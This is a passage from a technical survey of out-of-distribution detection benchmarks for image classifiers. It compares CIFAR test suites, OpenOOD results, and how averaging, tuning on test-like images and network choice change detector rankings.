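| Vision Transformer | Mahalanobis | 95.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
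| Vision Transformer | Cosine | 91.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On ConvNeXt, ViM is the best of these detectors on photographs, but it accepts all solid black, white and grey images as in-distribution. Its AUROC on photographs does not reveal this failure. ViM, the Mahalanobis detector and a variant of the Mahalanobis detector each failed several of the 17 tests on at least 21 of the 26 classifiers, while the cosine detector failed several on seven classifiers.

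These failures matter more in practice than failures on independent noise, because a camera can send a black frame when something covers the lens, or a white one when there is a fault or too much light. The results also justify running several tests that look redundant. ViM on ConvNeXt passes the single-colour test easily, since a random colour is rarely close to black, white or grey, and someone who ran only that test would miss the problem.

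The black and white columns also show the all-or-nothing effect most clearly. All plain black images are identical apart from their size, so they should all get the same score, and every entry is exactly 0 or 100. An average of these entries would mostly reflect how many tests fell on the wrong side of the threshold, so there is good reason to count them explicitly as passes and failures.

An engineer can block black frames with a line of code, and independent noise with the neighbour rule above, but the detector still needs to recognise both because such rules cover only faults that someone has thought of. A detector that accepts a blank image as a typical photograph may also accept other blank-looking inputs that no rule covers. Training on difficult outliers doesn't by itself fix the easy cases. When Hendrycks's group gave hard outliers more weight in Outlier Exposure, detection improved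 on the hardest anomalies but became slightly worse on noise.

The 17 tests need some changes to suit CIFAR. Several of them blur noise over distances of 10 to 85 pixels, which would leave little more than a faint gradient on a 32-pixel image. The blur of 1 to 2.5 pixels that Hein's group used is a better fit. The 10% pass mark needs no change. Under it, the MSP in Liang's experiments passes the Gaussian and uniform tests on the CIFAR-10 Wide ResNet and fails both on the other three networks. The CIFAR-10 DenseNet fails the Gaussian test only narrowly, with an FPR95 of 12.3% and an AUROC of 97.5%, while the CIFAR-100 Wide ResNet accepts almost every noise image. Reporting the AUROC with each failure, rather than only counting failures, would show how far the noise scores are from the threshold.

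## The standard CIFAR suites and what each is meant to measure

A suite is a fixed group of OOD test sets with rules for preparing the images and reporting the scores. Suites are meant to make papers comparable, but CIFAR has had at least six, and they differ in what they count as correct. For example, one rewards a detector for flagging noise, while another penalizes it for flagging a dog from a different dataset.

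### What researchers were using

*Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* counted the datasets in 63 papers published from 2015 to 2021. These were the ten most popular:

| Dataset | Share of papers (%) | Papers using it as ID | Papers using it as OOD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 87 | 55 | 39 |
| CIFAR-100 | 57 | 26 | 24 |
| SVHN | 57 | 20 | 34 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 56 | 32 | 29 |
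| Tiny ImageNet | 38 | 13 | 21 |
| LSUN | 37 | 0 | 23 |
| Gaussian noise | 22 | 1 | 14 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 19 | 9 | 9 |
| Textures | 17 | 0 | 11 |
| Places365 | 17 | 1 | 11 |

Every surveyed paper that used CIFAR-10 used it as ID data, and most also used it as OOD data for another network. According to the survey, researchers made these choices largely for convenience, since small images allow quick experiments and established datasets allow comparison with earlier work.

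The counts end before most researchers had a common benchmark to follow. *OpenOOD v1.5* later charted the test sets used in more than 100 conference papers and still found no consistent pattern.

### The suites before OpenOOD

This table shows the OOD sets for a CIFAR-10 network, with each suite dated by its conference publication. For a CIFAR-100 network, CIFAR-10 replaces CIFAR-100 as an OOD set.

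| OOD set | ODIN, 2018 | Outlier Exposure, 2019 | Six-set, 2020 | SC-OOD, 2021 | OpenOOD v1, 2022 | OpenOOD v1.5, 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic images | Gaussian, uniform | Gaussian, Rademacher, blobs | – | – | – | – |
| SVHN | – | yes | yes | yes | – | far |
| Textures | – | yes | yes | yes | far | far |
| Places365 | – | yes | yes | yes | far | far |
| LSUN | cropped, resized | yes | cropped, resized | yes | – | – |
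| iSUN | yes | – | yes | – | – | – |
| Tiny ImageNet | cropped, resized | – | – | yes | near | near |
| CIFAR-100 | – | yes | – | yes | near | near |
| MNIST | – | – | – | – | far | far |
| Fashion-MNIST | – | – | – | – | far | – |

The ODIN suite defines OOD by source and tests whether a score can distinguish the training source from another. It has five sets of photographs and two of noise, with results reported separately for each. Its main gap is near-OOD images, although Liang's group tested held-out CIFAR-100 classes in a separate experiment. The faulty resizing also affects several of the photograph sets, so a detector can do well on them without recognising their content.

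The Outlier Exposure suite tests whether training on auxiliary outliers helps a model detect kinds of images absent from that training data. Variety therefore matters more than realism, which explains why four of the eight sets are noise, computer-generated blobs or textures. The suite includes the other CIFAR dataset as a regular member, but this is the only set of object photographs, so the suite is a weak test of new object classes. Its error rates can't be compared with ODIN's because it uses the reversed FPR95.

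The energy-score paper used six sets: SVHN, Textures, Places365, LSUN-C, LSUN-R and iSUN. Compared with the Outlier Exposure suite, this suite drops the synthetic images and the other CIFAR dataset and brings back two of ODIN's badly resized sets. Four of the six show scenes, and none is near-OOD. Researchers now seem to use the suite mainly because it lets them compare a new method with years of older results.

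Even so, papers that appear to share this suite often use different datasets or networks. *Halt the Hallucination* (2026) adds MNIST and uses a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-34 for CIFAR-100. Lee and colleagues list only one LSUN set and train a 40-layer Wide ResNet on heavily altered images. The two papers' averages therefore cover different datasets and networks.

SC-OOD, which relabels its images, is the only one of the six suites that tests whether a model accepts images of known classes from another source as well as whether it rejects unknown ones. It is meant to measure whether a model can recognise what an image shows, regardless of its source. But it covers only a mild change, from one collection of ordinary photographs to another, and doesn't include, for example, blurred photographs or drawings of dogs.

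### OpenOOD and its second version

*OpenOOD* began as a response to selective and inconsistent testing. Some papers reported only the datasets on which their method did well, and papers that supposedly used the same benchmark prepared the data differently. Scores on some tests had passed 99%, where a rise from 99.2% to 99.4% has little value. The first version put 35 methods into one codebase and ran them on nine benchmarks, four of them for OOD detection.

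It trained each method only once, which the paper lists as a weakness. Some results changed a great deal in version 1.5:

| Method | ID data | v1 near / far AUROC (%) | v1.5 near / far AUROC (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | CIFAR-10 | 86.9 / 89.6 | 88.0 / 90.7 |
| KNN | CIFAR-10 | 90.5 / 92.8 | 90.6 / 93.0 |
| Energy | CIFAR-100 | 71.3 / 68.0 | 80.9 / 79.8 |
| Outlier Exposure | CIFAR-10 | 76.4 / 75.2 | 94.8 / 96.0 |
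| MCD | CIFAR-10 | 25.7 / 25.4 | 91.0 / 91.0 |

KNN scores an image by its distance to the nearest training images in the network's feature space. The far-OOD groups differ by one dataset, so the near-OOD figures are the better comparison.

The v1 energy result looks like a mistake. Energy normally scores close to the largest logit, and the two are within 0.2 points of each other in v1.5, but in v1 the largest logit scored 81.0% on the same near group. Outlier Exposure's CIFAR-100 network classified only 51.4% of images correctly in v1, against 76.8% in v1.5. The first version had used the whole Tiny ImageNet training set as outliers, including cats and dogs, without tuning the methods for such data. A shared benchmark makes errors like these easier to find, but they would also carry over to any work that copied the v1 baselines.

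The v1.5 procedure for CIFAR-10 works like this:

1. Train a ResNet-18 on the 50,000 training images for 100 passes. Do this three times, from different random starts.
2. Set aside 1,000 of the 10,000 CIFAR test images for choosing a detector's settings, and test on the other 9,000.
3. Remove the Tiny ImageNet and Places365 images that SC-OOD identified as overlapping with CIFAR's classes.
4. Set aside another 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images, from 20 classes, as OOD validation data. None of these classes appears in the OOD test sets.
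5. If a method trains on outliers, give it TIN-597. This starts from the 800 ImageNet classes that aren't in Tiny ImageNet and leaves out 203 related to CIFAR, with WordNet as the guide.
6. Compute a score for each OOD set, average within the near group and within the far group, and report the mean and spread over the three runs.

The CIFAR-100 benchmark follows the same steps with the two CIFAR datasets swapped.

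LSUN is absent from both versions. *OpenOOD v1.5* explains that it excludes LSUN-R and the resized Tiny ImageNet files because their obvious artefacts make detection trivial. That reason doesn't apply to LSUN-C or the corrected LSUN files, but Places365 already covers scenes. Noise is also absent, and the paper's comparison with earlier suites doesn't mention it. The most likely reason is that the benchmark aims to give more weight to difficult near-OOD images, and noise would only have added to the far-OOD group. Because the suite doesn't test plain noise or black frames, a detector can top the CIFAR leaderboards while accepting both as in-distribution.

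OpenOOD v1 counted ID images as positive, while v1.5 counts OOD images as positive, so its FPR95 should be the share of ID images wrongly flagged as OOD when 95% of OOD images are detected. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the one behind ODIN) describes FPR95 the other way round. But it reports 53.10% for the MSP on CIFAR-100 images, compared with OpenOOD's 53.08%, and the other baselines match just as closely, so one of the two descriptions is almost certainly wrong. The paper also says the network is a ResNet-50, although the matching figures are for OpenOOD's ResNet-18.

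### Near and far as labels

The first version defined near-OOD sets as having only a semantic shift, and far-OOD sets as also having an obvious covariate shift. Version 1.5 groups the CIFAR sets by content. The near sets, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, show particular objects, as CIFAR-10 does, while the far sets show digits, textures or scenes.

Later papers sometimes oversimplify the distinction between near and far OOD. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) labels the far group "covariate shift" and the near group "semantic shift", although a house number in the far group both looks different and belongs to a new class. A high far-OOD score is therefore not evidence that a detector can handle covariate shift within a known class, such as by accepting a blurred photo of a dog.

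*OpenOOD v1.5* also equates near with hard and far with easy, which works for CIFAR-10 but not for CIFAR-100. With a CIFAR-100 network, the MSP scores 80.3% on the near group and 77.8% on the far group. Of the benchmark's 20 methods that work on an already trained network, nine score lower on the far group. For ImageNet, the benchmark avoids the problem by defining the groups by measured difficulty, since 1,000 varied classes leave no obvious line between near and far.

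### Full-spectrum detection

Version 1.5 also has a full-spectrum setting, which tests whether a detector accepts familiar objects in an unfamiliar style. It keeps the same OOD images but adds covariate-shifted images of the trained classes to the ID side, so flagging these added images as OOD counts as an error.

The added images come from three collections. ImageNet-C contains corrupted photographs, and the benchmark randomly draws 10,000 of them across 15 kinds of corruption and five levels of severity. ImageNet-R contains images in different styles, and ImageNet-V2 is a newly collected test set for the same classes.

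Near-OOD AUROC falls by more than 10 points for most detectors on ImageNet-1K. The MSP drops from 76.0% to 60.8% on the near group and from 85.2% to 72.3% on the far group. MOS, which sorts classes into broader groups during training, loses the least, dropping from 72.9% to 66.2% on the near group. Training on altered images also helps, and a network trained that way has the best near-OOD result in the study, 69.7%.

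Some of the fall is not a failure if the aim is to catch wrong answers, because the full-spectrum score penalises a detector for flagging images that the classifier gets wrong. The classifier's accuracy on the enlarged ID set was only 54.4%, down from 76.2%.

OpenOOD's *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) lists six leaderboards. Two are full-spectrum, meaning they test whether a detector wrongly flags images of known classes as OOD because of blur, noise or a change of style. Both use ImageNet, so none of the standard CIFAR suites measures this. Lee and colleagues use corrupted CIFAR-100 images, but they corrupt the OOD images in the same way, so their test measures whether a detector can still find new classes when all the images are corrupted.

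### Current scores

The table combines AUROCs from *OpenOOD v1.5* and three 2026 papers. *RankOOD* trains a network to put all the classes in a consistent order for each image. *Perturb and Correct* builds an ensemble from altered copies of one trained network, and *AOE* changes the labels given to outliers during Outlier Exposure. LogitNorm rescales the logits to a fixed length during training, and RotPred trains the network to recognise rotations as well as classes.

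| Detector | Trains on outliers | CIFAR-10 near (%) | CIFAR-10 far (%) | CIFAR-100 near (%) | CIFAR-100 far (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | no | 88.0 | 90.7 | 80.3 | 77.8 |
| KNN | no | 90.6 | 93.0 | 80.2 | 82.4 |
| LogitNorm | no | 92.3 | 96.7 | 78.5 | 81.5 |
| RotPred | no | 92.7 | 96.6 | 76.4 | 88.4 |
| *RankOOD* | no | 90.2 | 93.2 | 80.7 | 83.6 |
| *Perturb and Correct* | no | 91.6 | 95.1 | – | – |
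| Outlier Exposure | yes | 94.8 | 96.0 | 88.3 | 81.4 |
| *AOE* | yes | 95.6 | 97.0 | 88.3 | 86.0 |

The far group for CIFAR-10 is close to saturated. LogitNorm scores 99.1% on MNIST and 98.3% on SVHN, and Outlier Exposure scores 99.6% on SVHN. These two sets are no longer much use for comparing strong detectors.

In the CIFAR-100 far group, different detectors get nearly perfect scores on different datasets but do much worse on others. An ensemble of Mahalanobis scores from several layers reaches 98.2% on MNIST but 42.3% on Places365, which is worse than guessing. CIDER, a method that trains each class into a tight cluster, scores 97.2% on SVHN and 68.1% on MNIST. *Neuron Activation Coverage* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) presents a detector that checks whether neurons behave as they did on the training images. It scores 93.2% on MNIST and only 73.1% on Places365. The best of the 35 methods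 in *RankOOD*'s tables scores 83.4% on Places365.

Detection of CIFAR-10 images with a CIFAR-100 network has hardly improved. The MSP scores 78.5%, none of the other 34 methods in those tables beats it by as much as one point, and *RankOOD* itself gets 78.8%. In November 2026, *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* combined the MSP with distances from class centres. This improved on the MSP for every other pair in the CIFAR benchmarks but did worse on this one.

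Outlier Exposure's 88.3% on the CIFAR-100 near group is the average of 99.9% on Tiny ImageNet and 76.7% on CIFAR-10, the harder of the two, where it does worse than the MSP. *OpenOOD v1.5* points out that the outliers in TIN-597 resemble Tiny ImageNet. The two share no classes, but both come from ImageNet, and the network may have learned to recognise the source. Keeping the classes separate wasn't enough to make Tiny ImageNet a test of new kinds of image.

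### When the network has already seen the "unseen" classes

Many recent detectors build on CLIP, the model trained to match pictures with captions. They compare an image with the names of the ID classes and with a list of other words, often called negative labels, and flag it if the other words fit better. *TINS* (2026) and *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) both report CIFAR results on the OpenOOD sets:

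| ID → OOD | MSP, trained on CIFAR only (%) | *TINS* (%) | *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 87.2 | 92.3 | 91.8 |
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | 78.5 | 82.3 | 84.2 |
| CIFAR-10 → MNIST | 92.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

MNIST is now completely saturated for these detectors. On the whole CIFAR-100 far group, *TINS* has an FPR95 of 2.9%.

The doubt about Fort's pretrained networks also applies to CLIP, which learned from a huge number of captioned web pictures. These must have included handwritten digits, rooms and all of CIFAR's animals, so "out of distribution" here means "not on the list of classes for this task". That still satisfies the class definition and is useful to someone who wants a CIFAR-10 classifier to reject digits, but recognising a digit as a digit is ordinary classification.

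OpenOOD keeps its outlier training classes separate from its test classes but can't do the same for CLIP, an exception it notes in a footnote. Tables that rank CLIP detectors against networks trained only on CIFAR therefore compare two different tasks.

CIFAR-10 is still hard to separate from CIFAR-100, although CLIP can recognize the objects in both. When Fort's group gave CLIP the class names of both datasets, CLIP scored over ten points higher than these detectors do with CIFAR-100 as the ID data. The versions of CLIP and the methods differ, but the gap suggests that much of the difficulty comes from detectors not being told which other classes to expect.

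How much pretraining helps depends on the model and the type of OOD data. *OpenOOD v1.5* compared three networks of the same size on ImageNet-1K. CLIP, without further training, clearly beat an ordinary classifier on far-OOD images but had mixed results on near-OOD ones. DINOv2, which was pretrained without labels and then given a simple classifier on top, beat the ordinary classifier in every comparison.

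### The case for small suites

CIFAR experiments take little compute. *RankOOD* reports that 200 passes of LogitNorm training take about 28 minutes on CIFAR-10 and 15 days on ImageNet-1K. On the same hardware, training 50 LogitNorm networks on ImageNet-1K would take about two years. *Perturb and Correct*, which uses a different setup, estimates that training 50 networks on CIFAR-10 would take about 4.6 days.

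CIFAR models take little compute to train, so researchers can repeat runs, which they often don't do on large benchmarks. *OpenOOD v1.5* trains every method three times on CIFAR and on ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet. It has no repeated runs for ImageNet-1K, so its results can't show whether a one-point lead there is due to chance. Three of the methods needed too much compute to train on ImageNet at all.

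Results on the small suites are also easy to reproduce. OpenOOD has released its trained CIFAR networks, and *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* matches its AUROCs for the MSP on CIFAR-100 to within about 0.01 points. However, papers that use the released networks all share the same three training runs, so their agreement confirms the calculation but doesn't show that a network from a fourth run would behave the same way.

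### Does a CIFAR ranking carry over to ImageNet?

*OpenOOD v1.5* found no method that performs best on every benchmark. ReAct and ASH, which both alter the network's features before scoring, do very well on ImageNet and poorly on CIFAR, while KNN and RotPred do the opposite. On CIFAR-10 near-OOD images, RotPred beats the MSP by 4.7 points and LogitNorm beats it by 4.3. On ImageNet-1K, RotPred beats the MSP by only half a point, and LogitNorm scores 1.4 points below it.

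For a more general check, the full results table includes nineteen methods that work on an already trained network and have scores on every benchmark. The figures below are rank correlations of their AUROCs between benchmarks, with near groups compared to near groups and far groups to far groups. A value of 1 means that the methods have the same order on two benchmarks, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated.

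| Ranking on | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.62 |

A method's rank on CIFAR-10 is nearly useless for predicting its rank on ImageNet-1K. Of the 19 methods, KNN ranks first on CIFAR-10's near group but fifteenth on ImageNet-1K's, while ASH goes from sixteenth to first. CIFAR-100 is a much better guide, perhaps because networks with 100 or 1,000 classes make less certain predictions than those with 10.

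Part of the agreement comes from methods that do badly everywhere. Four methods (two versions of the Mahalanobis score, Gram matrices and RankFeat) score below 70% on the near groups of both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. Without them, the near-OOD correlation with ImageNet-1K drops from 0.69 to 0.39 for CIFAR-100, and from 0.28 to about −0.1 for CIFAR-10. The correlation between CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 stays high, at 0.81. So CIFAR-100 is useful for ruling out methods that will fail on ImageNet-1K, but it is a weak basis for choosing among the rest.

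Besides the dataset, the network may also affect how the methods rank. The CIFAR and ImageNet-200 results come from a ResNet-18 trained in much the same way, while the ImageNet-1K results come from a pretrained ResNet-50. When *OpenOOD v1.5* replaced the ResNet-50 with transformers, ASH and ReAct got much worse, and RMDS, the later version of the Mahalanobis score, did much better by comparison. Rankings can change with the network even on ImageNet, so testing on larger photographs doesn't remove the need to test the methods on the network someone plans to use.

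## How averages, tuning and training runs change the ranking

Detector rankings can also change while the ID dataset and network type stay the same. They depend on which test sets go into the average, which images researchers use to tune each detector, and even the random seed used for training.

### What goes into an average

The Outlier Exposure paper summarises each network with one average over all its OOD test sets. These are the individual results in the CIFAR-100 average, each a mean of ten runs. Hendrycks and colleagues use the reversed FPR95, so the figures are the shares of CIFAR-100 images wrongly flagged as OOD.

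| OOD test set | MSP (%) | With Outlier Exposure (%) | Improvement (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian noise | 54.3 | 12.1 | 42.2 |
| Rademacher noise | 39.0 | 17.1 | 21.9 |
| Blobs | 58.0 | 12.1 | 45.9 |
| Textures | 71.5 | 54.4 | 17.1 |
| SVHN | 69.3 | 42.9 | 26.4 |
| Places365 | 70.4 | 49.8 | 20.6 |
| LSUN | 74.0 | 57.5 | 16.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.9 | 62.1 | 2.8 |
| Mean of all eight | 62.7 | 38.5 | 24.2 |

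The three synthetic sets account for 57% of the total improvement from Outlier Exposure. Without them, Outlier Exposure lowers the average error rate from 70.0% to 53.3%, a reduction of 17 points instead of 24. On CIFAR-10, the only set that shows objects of new classes in ordinary photographs, the error rate hardly changes. The average would therefore mislead someone who wants to know whether Outlier Exposure helps a CIFAR-100 network detect objects of new classes.

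An equal-weight average makes an assumption about what a system will meet. This is easiest to see with AUROC. If a share $w_i$ of the OOD images comes from test set $i$, the AUROC for the whole mixture is

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{mix}}=\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{AUROC}_i$$

When the eight test sets are weighted equally, three in every eight unfamiliar inputs are noise or computer-generated blobs, and one in eight is a photograph of an unfamiliar object. On that mixture, Outlier Exposure raises the CIFAR-100 network's AUROC by 14.8 points, from 73.1% to 87.9%. The gain would be 8.6 points if half of the unfamiliar inputs looked like CIFAR-10 and the other seven sets shared the rest equally, and 2.0 points if 90% looked like CIFAR-10.

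The ordinary FPR95 averages in the same way, because it uses one threshold for every OOD set. The reversed version needs a separate threshold for each set, so the 38.5% in the table is not the error rate of any detector someone could run.

Nobody knows the true mixture of out-of-distribution images, and weighting every dataset equally does not weight every kind of image equally. Four of the sets in the six-set suite show scenes, so scenes get two-thirds of the weight, and adding another scene dataset would increase that share. Noise can also have a disproportionate effect on an average, because its FPR95 can drop from nearly 100% to nearly 0% with a modest change in AUROC. In an average over eight sets, one such drop lowers the result by about 12 points.

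### No detector wins everywhere

Papers often introduce a detector by showing that it beats earlier ones on a chosen group of datasets. In *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021), Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues tested whether such wins hold up under one training procedure. They trained 34-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and used seven OOD datasets: those three, STL-10, celebrity faces from CelebA, and the resized versions of Tiny ImageNet and LSUN. They excluded pairs of training and OOD datasets that shared many classes, which left 16 pairs. They ran each experiment three times and didn't tune the detectors on OOD images.

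No detector was best throughout. The Mahalanobis score beat ODIN on 12 pairs and lost on four. Even the MSP, the weakest overall, beat each of the others on two. Four of the pairs show how the order reverses (AUROC):

| ID → OOD | MSP (%) | ODIN (%) | Mahalanobis (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 86.7 | 85.6 | 89.7 |
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 95.0 | 95.7 | 95.1 |
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | 78.1 | 78.5 | 75.3 |
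| CIFAR-100 → SVHN | 80.7 | 81.2 | 88.1 |

With a CIFAR-10 network, the Mahalanobis score performs best on the near-OOD set and ODIN performs best on SVHN, by a narrow margin. With a CIFAR-100 network, ODIN performs best on the near-OOD set and Mahalanobis on SVHN. A rule such as "use Mahalanobis for far-OOD images" would therefore fit only the CIFAR-100 network.

A single test set can change which detector has the better average. Over the five OOD sets that Tajwar's group used with CIFAR-100, the Mahalanobis score averages 82.3% and ODIN averages 81.5%. Without SVHN, ODIN leads because its average stays at 81.5% while the Mahalanobis average drops to 80.9%.

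Two small artificial examples show that reversals like these can occur without any fault in the experiments. In each, a linear classifier perfectly separates two training classes of points on a plane. In the first, the classes are centred on (−10, −10) and (−2, −2), and the OOD points on (6.5, 6.5). The boundary between the classes runs through about (−6, −6), so the OOD points lie further from it than any ID point. The classifier is therefore most confident about the OOD points, and the MSP's AUROC is 0%. A detector that measures the distance to the nearest training point scores 100%.

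In the second example, the OOD points lie near the boundary between the two classes, and the MSP scores 100%. A few stray members of one class lie there too, so the distance detector rates the OOD points as familiar and scores 32.5%. If the detector instead averages the distance to all the training points in each class and takes the smaller average, the stray points matter less and it also scores 100%. The MSP and the distance detector measure different things, so which is better depends on where the OOD inputs lie.

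The ranking also depends on the amount of training data. When Tajwar's group trained on a tenth of each ID dataset, the Mahalanobis score beat ODIN on only three of the 16 pairs, down from 12. They attribute the drop to the score's covariance matrix, which is hard to estimate from few images.

The ranking can also reverse between test suites. In *Mining In-distribution Attributes in Outliers for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Lei, Ji and Liu (2025) averaged over six OOD sets and found the Mahalanobis score the best of seven detectors that use an already trained CIFAR-100 network, at 87.4% against 79.4% for the next best. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, both versions of the Mahalanobis score fell below 70% on the CIFAR-100 near group, where the MSP reached 80.3%. The networks differ, and the groups may have computed the score slightly differently, but the two papers could easily lead readers to opposite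 conclusions about whether to use it.

### Tuning on images from the test set

ODIN has two settings, the temperature and the size of the pixel shift. To choose them, Liang and colleagues held out 1,000 images from each OOD dataset and tried all 210 combinations of ten temperatures and 21 shift sizes. For each dataset, they kept the combination with the lowest FPR95 on the held-out images and tested it on the remaining images.

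No image is used for both tuning and testing. But the held-out images come from the same collection as the test images and were cropped or resized the same way, so the search can pick settings that suit that source. The procedure also produces a different detector for each OOD dataset, whereas a detector in use has one temperature and one shift size, because the source of each new image is unknown.

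Tajwar's group measured how much this kind of tuning is worth. They compared fixed settings with the best settings for each pair, out of 44 combinations for ODIN and 11 for the Mahalanobis score. They recorded the best result in each case, so the tuned figures are a best case. These are the AUROCs for a CIFAR-100 network:

| OOD test set | ODIN, fixed (%) | ODIN, tuned (%) | Mahalanobis, fixed (%) | Mahalanobis, tuned (%) |
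| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 78.5 | 78.5 | 75.3 | 75.3 |
| STL-10 | 79.8 | 79.8 | 77.6 | 77.6 |
| SVHN | 81.2 | 96.2 | 88.1 | 94.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet, resized | 83.1 | 90.1 | 83.7 | 89.3 |
| LSUN, resized | 84.7 | 91.5 | 86.9 | 91.8 |
| Mean | 81.5 | 87.2 | 82.3 | 85.7 |

Tuning changes the winner on SVHN, on Tiny ImageNet and in the average. It doesn't improve results on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, the two sets of ordinary object photographs without the old resizing fault. The gain comes entirely from SVHN and the two badly resized sets, where a detector can exploit differences in how the images look.

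Tuning can matter much more when the network is weaker. When the network was trained on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training data, ODIN's AUROC on SVHN was 55.5% with fixed settings and 93.5% with tuned ones. Reporting only the tuned figure would hide that the detector was little better than chance without tuning.

Liang's group wrote that the choice of OOD images for tuning "appears to be unimportant". This may be true among the sets in their main experiments, which have a lot in common. Several are scene photographs, and several went through the same faulty resizing. The claim holds less well for near-OOD images. The best temperature for the group's held-out CIFAR-100 classes was 1, while high temperatures usually helped on the other sets. In Tajwar's experiments, the best shift for a CIFAR-100 network was 0.01 on SVHN and zero on CIFAR-10.

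Tajwar's group also found that the shift size that worked best on SVHN with all the training data worked very poorly with a tenth of it, and vice versa. A wrong setting can therefore hurt performance substantially, which different best settings alone wouldn't show, because performance could be nearly the same over a wide range. The group warns that an arbitrary shift can make ODIN worse than the MSP, so their fixed setting uses no shift.

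### Choosing settings without OOD images

Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, removed the need for OOD images. They fixed the temperature at 1,000 for the ordinary ODIN baseline, since the benefit of raising it levels off. For the pixel shift, they tried six sizes and kept the one that gives ID validation images the highest total score:

$$\varepsilon^*=\arg\max_{\varepsilon}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{in}}^{\text{val}}}S(\hat x_\varepsilon)$$

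where $\hat x_\varepsilon$ is the image after a shift of size $\varepsilon$ and $S$ is the detector's score. The same shift then applies to every OOD dataset. The rule relies on ODIN's observation that shifting raises ID scores more than OOD scores. It never checks whether this holds for the images that the detector will meet, which is the price of not looking at them.

They also changed the classifier. An ordinary softmax gives the probability of each class on the assumption that the image is in-distribution. By the rule for conditional probability,

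$$p(y\mid \mathrm{in},x)=\frac{p(y,\mathrm{in}\mid x)}{p(\mathrm{in}\mid x)}$$

Suppose an image has a 10% chance of being in-distribution and a 9% chance of being both in-distribution and a dog. The softmax should then give "dog" 90% confidence, although the image is probably neither. To separate the two probabilities, Hsu's group compute each logit as a class score $h_i(x)$ divided by a number $g(x)$ that depends on the image but not the class. The detector uses either the largest $h_i(x)$ or $g(x)$ as its score. They acknowledge that this structure encourages the network to learn the two probabilities but doesn't guarantee it.

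Hsu's group report that their method, which isn't tuned on OOD images, improves greatly on ODIN and performs close to, and sometimes better than, methods that are. A strong detector therefore doesn't need OOD images for tuning. But the new method also changes the network, so the results don't show that the original ODIN would perform as well without them.

Another option is to tune on made-up OOD images. Outlier Exposure has a setting for how much weight the auxiliary images get in training. Hendrycks's group chose it early on, using uniform noise and altered training images, such as averages of two photographs, pictures cut into 16 shuffled pieces, and pictures with inverted colours. They then used a weight of 0.5 for all the image experiments. Uniform noise resembles the Gaussian noise in the test, but a single shared weight can do little to fit either kind of noise. OpenOOD uses real photographs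 instead.

### A third dataset for the final test

Shafaei and colleagues turned the separation of tuning and testing into a protocol, which they call OD-test. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, one round works like this:

1. Train the classifier on CIFAR-10 alone.
2. Choose the detector's threshold and other settings so that it separates held-out CIFAR-10 images from one outlier dataset, such as handwritten digits.
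3. Measure its accuracy on an equal mixture of new CIFAR-10 images and a different outlier dataset, such as pictures of clothing.
4. Repeat with other choices of the two outlier datasets, and average.

Accuracy here means the share of images that the detector puts on the correct side of the threshold, so guessing gives 50%. High accuracy is harder to achieve than a high AUROC. Suppose all CIFAR images score above 0.9, all digits score 0.5 and all clothing scores 0.7. The AUROC is 100% for both outlier sets. But a threshold of 0.6, which separates CIFAR from the digits perfectly, accepts every clothing image as CIFAR, so accuracy on the final test is 50%.

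The study used six in-distribution datasets, from handwritten digits to STL-10, and added another image collection and two kinds of noise as outliers. This gave 308 combinations of three datasets, compared with 46 pairs for the usual two-dataset test. A classifier trained directly to separate two datasets fell to 68% accuracy on a third. More generally, the more freedom a method had to fit the outliers it saw, the further its accuracy dropped. ODIN did best on the more complex images, but its average accuracy was below 80%.

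Surprisingly, a simple method that compares an image's raw pixels with those of the nearest training image beat both the MSP and an ensemble of five networks on average. Detectors built on VGG-16, an older network design, generally beat those built on a 50-layer ResNet, even though the ResNets classified images more accurately.

The average over 308 combinations still depends on the choice of datasets, and it includes many tests on small grey digits, where nearest-neighbour methods are strong. The combinations are also not independent, because they reuse the same nine outlier sources and the same trained networks, so error bars that assume independence are probably too narrow.

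### Auxiliary outliers that resemble the test images

This concern is stronger for methods such as Outlier Exposure, which train on OOD images. If those images resemble the test images, a good score may show only that the network recognises a kind of image it has already learned to reject.

For the CIFAR networks, Hendrycks's group drew auxiliary images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the source of both CIFAR datasets, and removed every image that appears in either one. Other pictures of the same subjects stayed in. The remaining collection is so large and varied that it must include pickup trucks, bedrooms and streets, which count as new to a CIFAR-10 network in the test.

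Auxiliary images from the same source as CIFAR also have an advantage, because the network can't separate them from CIFAR by camera or resizing and has to use what they show. When the auxiliary images come from a different source, the network can learn to recognise the source instead, as probably happened with Tiny ImageNet and LSUN-R.

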